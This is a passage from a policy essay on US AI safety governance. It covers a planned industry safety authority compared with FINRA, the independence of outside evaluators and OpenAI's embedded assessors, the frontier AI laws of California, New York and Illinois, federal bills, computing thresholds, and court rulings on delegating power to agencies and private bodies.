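The fullest summary of the plan is in Chinese. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays The Information's account that Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the public-private version. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. The new body would:

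1. support outside testing of models before release;
2. set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
3. specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises;
4. accredit auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, how it would divide testing with the government's testing centre, or who could join. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but could come under the authority's standards if their models became capable enough.

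The working group's list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the non-profit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. The group had not approached everyone on the list. Barnes's inclusion shows how small the field is. If she took the post while still running METR, she would advise the body that accredits METR and its competitors. An authority could keep her out of accreditation decisions, but it might then lack the expertise of one of the few people qualified to make them.

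| | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Undecided, and no statute requires it |
| Money | Fees from more than 3,000 firms | Not announced, though Hassabis expected mostly industry money |
| Approval of rules | The SEC, after public comment | No public body |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Not announced |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced |
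| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not announced |

The authority could voluntarily copy some of FINRA's rules by giving outsiders a majority on the board, publishing drafts and creating an appeals panel. But its founders could change those rules later, while FINRA cannot abolish the SEC's right to review its decisions.

Having so few members would make the money problem worse. Suppose three companies each give the authority $50 million a year. If one leaves after an unfavorable report, the authority loses a third of its budget and may have to dismiss the people who wrote the report. The companies could reduce this danger by paying for five years in advance. A compulsory levy would be safer still, but only a legislature can impose one.

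SEC supervision also affects whether competitors can sue. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court let a broker bring an antitrust suit against the exchange for cutting off his telephone connections to members without a hearing. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), it blocked a suit over fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. An unsupervised AI authority would not have that protection if its standards excluded a rival's model. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about certain AI threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, but that activity is much narrower than setting standards for an industry.

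Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and wrote that the real dispute was over who writes the rules. Some people in the industry told The Information that the authority could become an entry barrier, particularly for open-source developers. There is little evidence for this yet, because the standards don't exist. An early sign will be whether the authority lets developers of open models help set the requirements for those models.

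Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. OpenAI's support for legislation makes his claim more believable. Still, legislators may feel less urgency to pass laws once the authority exists, whatever its founders intended.

The Live Science opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues for AI companies policing one another. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69 to 46 per cent in two years. One operator's failure had hurt the whole industry, so that December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at every plant. AI companies have a similar reason to restrain a reckless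 competitor. But the nuclear institute worked alongside a federal regulator that could shut down reactors, and its members were electric utilities that seldom competed for the same customers. AI companies compete directly, and might gain more from releasing a product first than they would lose if the industry's reputation suffered.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

Two California bills would give the state a role in deciding who may audit AI developers. An early 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers. Applicants had to explain how they would assess risks and stay independent of the industry, and the attorney general could revoke the designation of any that lost their independence. Certification was voluntary, but it gave developers some legal protection against later lawsuits over injury or property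 damage.

The 2025 version of AB 1405, a bill from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. It gave developers no protection from lawsuits. A public register would make it easier to find out that an auditor had a bad record, but it would reveal little about whether a new auditor was competent.

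Both bills let a public official, rather than the industry, decide which certifiers or auditors to admit. But under SB 813 a developer could choose which certifier to approach, and a register of auditors doesn't by itself change who hires them. Gujarat's regulator also certified auditors, and they still falsified readings because the plants chose and paid them.

To apply the lesson from Gujarat, a legislature could have the state agency assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. It would also need a way to repeat a sample of their work. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, but similar federal proposals had not become law by late November 2026. Because of the White House accord's December deadline, its signatories may hire auditors before the new authority has accredited any.

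### METR and its donors

Evaluators that take no money from developers avoid part of the problem. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks, relies on donations. Its policy is not to accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits.

Critics of METR focus instead on its ties to people who have funded Anthropic. Funders of AI safety research and investors in Anthropic are hard to separate because the research had few early supporters and some also bought shares in the company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has given generously to AI safety non-profits. A donor with shares in one developer could benefit if an evaluator treated that developer gently or its competitors harshly.

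METR's policy addresses the accusation that a developer buys favourable results, but it does not rule out influence from donors who also own shares in AI companies. Such a tie doesn't show that METR changed a finding. It would be stronger evidence if METR repeatedly gave Anthropic's models easier tests than OpenAI's, or repeatedly left out results that hurt Anthropic. METR could make such a pattern easier to detect by publishing its methods and its donors' shareholdings in these companies.

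If evaluators refused money from anyone connected to AI companies, they might have too little to pay skilled staff. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who thinks the field needs "a viable business model". Government grants would be one solution, but they would make evaluators dependent on ministers or presidents.

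### Evaluators inside the companies

According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access to verify safety measures. He committed Anthropic to the idea. Altman promised the same at OpenAI, where evaluators would have "employee-like access". Musk suggested that competing companies test one another's models.

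Permanent access would be a large improvement on the usual arrangement. The Council on Foreign Relations describes evaluators who work under confidentiality agreements and need the company's permission again for each release. An evaluator based at the company can follow a decision from the first worrying test to the launch. She can also compare what managers write in a safety report with what engineers tell her informally.

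CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might therefore cut corners on safety in private. OpenAI disputed this, saying that it was completing contracts with outside assessors and that working with independent safety organisations was central to its safety work.

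Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee who sends an evaluator an internal document may break a confidentiality rule and also reveal something the evaluator needs to know. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would have to know what the three employees shared, whether the evaluators already had permission to see it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that did not involve evaluators. Neither side's public statements answer these questions. Other employees may become more cautious even without knowing who was right.

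OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with "embedded assessors" from four organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought it fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow assignments, that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

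Another restriction came from one of the assessors, Apollo Research. OpenAI keeps a list of pre-approved employees. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who is not on the list and wants to report that her manager ignored a dangerous result would therefore have to let OpenAI know she was talking to Apollo.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied to the critics that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told the broadcaster that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company has legitimate secrets, including personal data and methods that competitors would like to copy. The need to protect them justifies confidentiality agreements and perhaps some closed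 files, but it is a weaker reason for the company to know which employees are speaking to the assessors.

Outsiders still learn more from the programme than they would from a published safety report. The assessors' public description of its limits is also useful, because a reader who knows that Apollo could not freely interview staff will give less weight to a clean report. Contracts that prevented assessors from disclosing such restrictions would be more worrying.

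### Private checkers and Lowi's pattern

The planned authority fits the second part of Lowi's pattern, bargaining with the affected firms, more closely than almost anything else in AI oversight. Three companies would write the first rules for their own industry. The White House suggested this arrangement after failing to agree on an alternative. Unlike the agencies Lowi described, which had vague statutes to interpret, the authority has no statute.

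The missing legal standard would matter much more if the authority's approval became compulsory. A voluntary authority would have little power over a developer that stayed away, unless customers or insurers demanded its approval. Hassabis wants frontier models to have to pass a review eventually. If Congress required this without defining an acceptable risk, the authority would have power similar to that of the trade associations under the recovery codes, and the courts would have to consider whether a private body may exercise it. When Congress gave FINRA's predecessor its role, the same act set standards and put the SEC in charge.

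Under present plans, people outside the industry would have little role in the authority. Hassabis would reserve board seats for technical experts and open-source developers, but he mentions none for workers, consumers or others whom AI systems might harm. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the public won't trust a body that tests only for the risks that companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. The technical experts could still represent the public's interest in avoiding disasters.

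It is too early to say whether the authority would be hard to undo. Its founders could abandon it next year. Accreditation could make it more durable, because auditors would invest in meeting its requirements and companies would require its certificates in their contracts. A legislature that later wanted a public regulator would face opposition from the auditors as well as the developers. The embedded programmes have the opposite problem of being too easy to undo, since OpenAI can narrow an assessor's access or let a contract expire.

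## Whether AI statutes can set clear rules

Lowi wanted legislatures to write clear rules and answer for them. The laws that three American states have passed on frontier AI developers offer a test of how far a legislature can do this. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

### What the three state laws require

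The three laws share most of their wording. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on those that earn over $500 million a year | The same | The same |
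| Required conduct | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, report incidents within 72 hours, help pay for the state's oversight | The same as New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Who decides what counts as safe | The developer | The developer, though a state office may add rules | The developer, with an auditor checking compliance |
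| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Expiry date | None | None | None |

Lowi would have liked the coverage rules, because a developer can check them by adding up the computing it used, including any later fine-tuning, and looking up its revenue. The computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, each a single step of arithmetic. The definition of a catastrophe has numerical thresholds too. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

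None of the laws sets a maximum acceptable probability for such a catastrophe. Each large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer also chooses its safeguards and decides whether they are adequate. It must then follow the framework, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

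This arrangement can punish a developer for being precise. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that scores above 60 on a certain virology test, while another promises to release a model only when its senior staff consider the safeguards adequate. Both then release models that score 65. Only the first has broken the law, provided the second company's staff did approve the release. The first could have avoided the violation by raising its limit to 70 on the morning of the release, because a developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and a justification.

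The state laws are still stronger than the voluntary commitments. California can penalise a large developer just for departing from its framework, whereas the FTC must show that customers were likely to be misled. But the fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers, and 0.005 per cent for a company with revenue of $20 billion, which the EU could fine up to $600 million. Developers below the threshold must also report serious incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three laws mention only large developers.

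California's legislators had a reasonable excuse for not setting a safety standard. They wrote that the act is meant to "create more transparency", and they had no well-tested number to adopt. Lowi himself accepted provisional arrangements if lawmakers later put what they had learned into the statute. Published frameworks and incident reports could supply that knowledge, but none of the three laws requires a legislature to use it.

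### How New York lost its public standard

The RAISE Act originally contained a safety standard that barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The legislature passed that version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and that the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law.

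Lowi might have shared Hochul's complaint, but he probably wouldn't have supported her solution. The amended act is more specific about what a company must publish, but it no longer limits the risk a company may take. "Unreasonable" is a vague word, but judges and juries apply it every day in negligence cases, and they decide what it means rather than the defendant.

Other changes suited developers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version drops the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and lowers the fines. This looks like corrosive capture, but Hochul's stated reason is also plausible, because companies that operate in both states would otherwise have faced two sets of rules. Records of who asked for each change would help show which explanation is right.

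New York gave an agency some power to fill the gap. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may make rules to carry out the act "as needed", and may consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. This grant is broad and comes with little guidance, but the clause's examples all concern information, such as sending frameworks to the office. A rule that capped a model's risk would therefore probably be challenged in court.

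New York courts would apply state law in that case, because the federal nondelegation doctrine and *Loper Bright* don't apply to state agencies. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's smoking rules because the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. A developer could argue that the legislature considered a public limit on risk and removed it.

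### An audit against the developer's own framework

Illinois kept the audit requirement that New York dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two laws. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the premises. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

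These rules prevent the most obvious ways of buying a good report. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another next year, and no official repeats any of the auditor's work. In Gujarat, auditors working under similar conditions passed most of the plants that broke the pollution limit.

Even an honest auditor would mainly check whether the developer had "substantially complied" with the law's requirements. If a developer perfectly follows a framework that allows the release of a dangerous model, the audit may find no violations. The auditor can recommend better procedures for complying, but the law gives it no power to set a lower threshold.

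At the bill's signing, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress had not acted because many of its members "are captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", according to the Springfield Business Journal. His accusation fits some of the industry's election spending, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have wanted their competitors to be safer. They may also have found the law easy to comply with, since they already published frameworks and it let them keep their own thresholds.

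### Federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further than the states towards a public standard. Under the July 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need assessments by private verification organisations that the under secretary licenses, much as Hadfield and Clark propose. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

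The bill defines acceptable protection as safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large both are. For example, a model might bring $50 billion in benefits but risk a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 1 in 100 the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Today's tests probably can't tell those two chances apart, so the result would depend on whose estimate the verifier accepted. The definition also permits more danger where the benefits are greater, even if the people who bear the danger aren't the ones who benefit.

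The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and for verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that another federal proposal depends on evaluation methods and certified assessors that "do not yet exist" and will take years to create. The FRONTIER Act would face the same problem. If officials had to meet the deadline without proven methods, the companies' existing frameworks would be the obvious source of methods.

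The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the NSA the decision on releasing covered models. As MeriTalk describes the bill, developers would have to give the agency access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

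Under this bill, no company would decide for itself what is safe, which answers the main complaint about the state laws. But the bill comes close to what Lowi disliked most, a separate decision on every case. MeriTalk's account lists the dangers the NSA would look for, but no level of danger at which it must object. The agency might demand strong safeguards from one developer and accept weaker ones from another, and outsiders might never learn why if the reasons were secret. The Commerce Department would write regulations for the scheme, and these could reduce the problem if they included public criteria.

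Crowell & Moring describe some bills with simpler rules. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their systems. An inspector could test that by asking for a demonstration, though a system that had copied itself elsewhere would be harder to check. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to deal with the risks. The ban's clarity depends on its definition of superintelligence, which includes the ability to speed up AI research. Existing models arguably do that already, so the ban's scope would depend largely on how many of the bill's other criteria a system had to meet.

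### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But President Trump can veto any bill, and current bills will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

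Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, counts the votes a bill would need: 60 senators to end a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. Even if every Democrat voted for it, the bill would need 4 Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin thinks 60 senators are probably within reach, but that a veto-proof majority might require "watering down the rules", which is Wilson's argument against Lowi applied to AI.

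The parties have not agreed on the FRONTIER Act either. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The July text would have overridden state laws that impose new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, according to BillTrack50. Committee leaders also disagree about who should handle AI. Some have lobbied against a special House panel to keep their own jurisdiction. The friendly committees in Lowi's farm example behaved the same way.

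On 16 September, before the elections, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders asking Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The letter also asks Congress to require independent audits and preserve states' right to go further. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, which later lost its public standard.

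The state laws would fail the coalition's test because they let each company set its own thresholds. The FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act might pass it. But "the government" could mean Congress or an agency, and Lowi cared about the difference. A statute that required an agency to make AI "safe" would satisfy the letter's main request and leave every hard choice to later bargaining. The signatories would at least be well placed to join that bargaining, unlike people with no organisation.

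### How quickly a computing threshold goes out of date

Defenders of delegation object that a clear rule soon becomes outdated, and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a good example. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, a ninth as many. The new model would be just as dangerous, but the state laws would not count it as a frontier model.

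The speed of this decline is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

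| Assumed rate of decline | Fall per year | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| The example above | 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

On all these estimates, the model falls well below the threshold within two years. But the rates may not apply to models of every size. Research by Gundlach and colleagues at MIT in 2025 suggested that much of the past gain came from methods that help large models far more than small ones.

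The leading developers will not usually escape the laws in this way, because they also use more computing each year for their newest models. The laws are more likely to miss the leaders' smaller models and those of other developers who match last year's abilities with less computing. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. The definition counts the computing used for a model's own training and later modifications, but it is unclear whether that includes the computing used to produce those answers.

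California's legislators acknowledged this weakness, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The choice of number also matters a great deal. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so the model in the example would still be just above the European threshold after two years.

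Other clear rules last much longer. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours and a ban on punishing whistleblowers do not depend on how efficiently anyone trains a model. Congress could leave truck weight limits alone for half a century because trucks and roads change slowly. Legislators can therefore write durable rules about a company's conduct, but any number used as a proxy for a model's abilities will need regular review.

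### Expiry dates and scheduled revision

Lowi proposed letting statutes expire after five to ten years so that outdated ones would not stay in force, but that is too slow for a computing threshold. If the computing needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that first needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 4 × 10²³ five years later. Making the whole law expire sooner would be risky, because a deadlocked legislature could let the incident-reporting requirements and whistleblower protections lapse along with the outdated threshold.

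A legislature can also put an expiry date on the part of a law it trusts least. An earlier federal draft, released in June 2026, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for only three years, according to Roll Call. The states could then have acted again unless Congress renewed the ban, so the companies that benefited from it would have needed to win enough votes in Congress to keep it.

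The three states chose to schedule regular recommendations to legislators, who may ignore them. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both are sensible tests of a clear rule. New York will publish yearly reports with recommended changes starting in 2028, and Illinois will do the same starting in 2029.

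The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the thresholds without a new statute, but not lower them. The under secretary would have to review them at least every two years and take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances usually call for a lower computing threshold, which would take a new statute. Raising the threshold could spare companies whose models had become harmless by comparison, but it would not cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

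A statute could instead schedule cuts to the threshold, for example to a third of its previous level each year, from 10²⁶ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ and then 1.1 × 10²⁵, unless the legislature voted for another figure. Companies could plan around the schedule, and no agency would have to bargain over it. The threshold would end up too high or too low if progress were faster or slower than expected, and it would cover more models each year, some of them harmless. The revenue test would exempt most small companies from the strictest duties, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. I still think a schedule is better than a fixed number, because a mistake in it would be visible and a legislature could correct it by changing one line.

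### What the courts allow

American courts are unlikely to force Congress to write clearer AI laws. The Supreme Court considered a loose mandate in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications companies to support service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress could not hand over this power without capping the amount.

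The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum, since the FCC may not collect more than the programme needs. She also wrote that the statute describes whom the money should help. The majority saw little value in requiring a numerical limit, because Congress could set one too high to matter. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks gives an agency at least as much guidance, so it would very probably survive the same test. The three dissenters would need two more votes to revive the kind of scrutiny that Lowi admired in *Schechter*.

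If the FRONTIER Act became law, *Loper Bright* would leave judges to decide what "catastrophic risk" means, but they would also enforce any clause that explicitly gave an agency discretion. The bill has several such clauses, including one that directs the under secretary to update the rules for frameworks as she "determines to be necessary or appropriate". A judge would check that she stayed within the limits of that discretion and gave adequate reasons. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to be highly deferential when reviewing such choices. *Loper Bright* therefore gives Congress a reason to delegate explicitly, but does not require it to specify what the agency should decide.

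The courts are stricter when an agency or a president claims a major power under a statute that does not clearly grant it. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six to three that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The FTC would probably fail for a similar reason if it tried to license frontier models under its power over "unfair methods of competition". Congress would have to create the licensing power expressly, but it could still leave the conditions for a licence fairly open.

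### Giving legal power to private bodies

Courts scrutinize delegations of power to private bodies more closely than delegations to agencies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for all the others. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a scheme in which boards of producers proposed coal prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. Judges have mostly followed that distinction since, letting a private body advise an agency or draft rules for it as long as the agency makes the final decision.

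The Court applied the same idea in *Consumers' Research*. A private company estimates how much money the FCC's programme will need each quarter, and the challengers claimed the company was in effect setting a tax. The Court disagreed because the company worked under the FCC's rules and the FCC could revise its figures.

The hardest recent cases concern horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for the sport under the FTC's supervision. A federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in 2022 that the FTC had too little control, since it could reject a rule only for conflicting with the statute. Congress then let the FTC change the authority's rules. In 2024 the same court accepted the rulemaking but objected that the authority could still investigate and punish people without enough supervision. Two other appeals courts upheld the whole scheme. The Supreme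 Court declined to review one of those rulings in 2024, and in June 2025 it sent the other ruling and the New Orleans one back for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*.

Even FINRA has faced this objection. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought the brokerage was likely to show that a private body could not put a firm out of business on its own authority.

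These cases matter for the FRONTIER Act because its private verifiers would do more than report. An applicant for a licence must explain how it would prescribe "corrective action" when a developer's safeguards fall short. If the under secretary could review and change such an instruction before it took effect, the arrangement would resemble the coal scheme that was upheld. If a verifier could bind a developer without that review, the developer would have a serious argument against the arrangement in court. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, calls it "a bold bet" to displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal act that courts might strike down. If a court struck down the verifiers' powers but upheld the ban on state rules, developers would have fewer duties than before the act.
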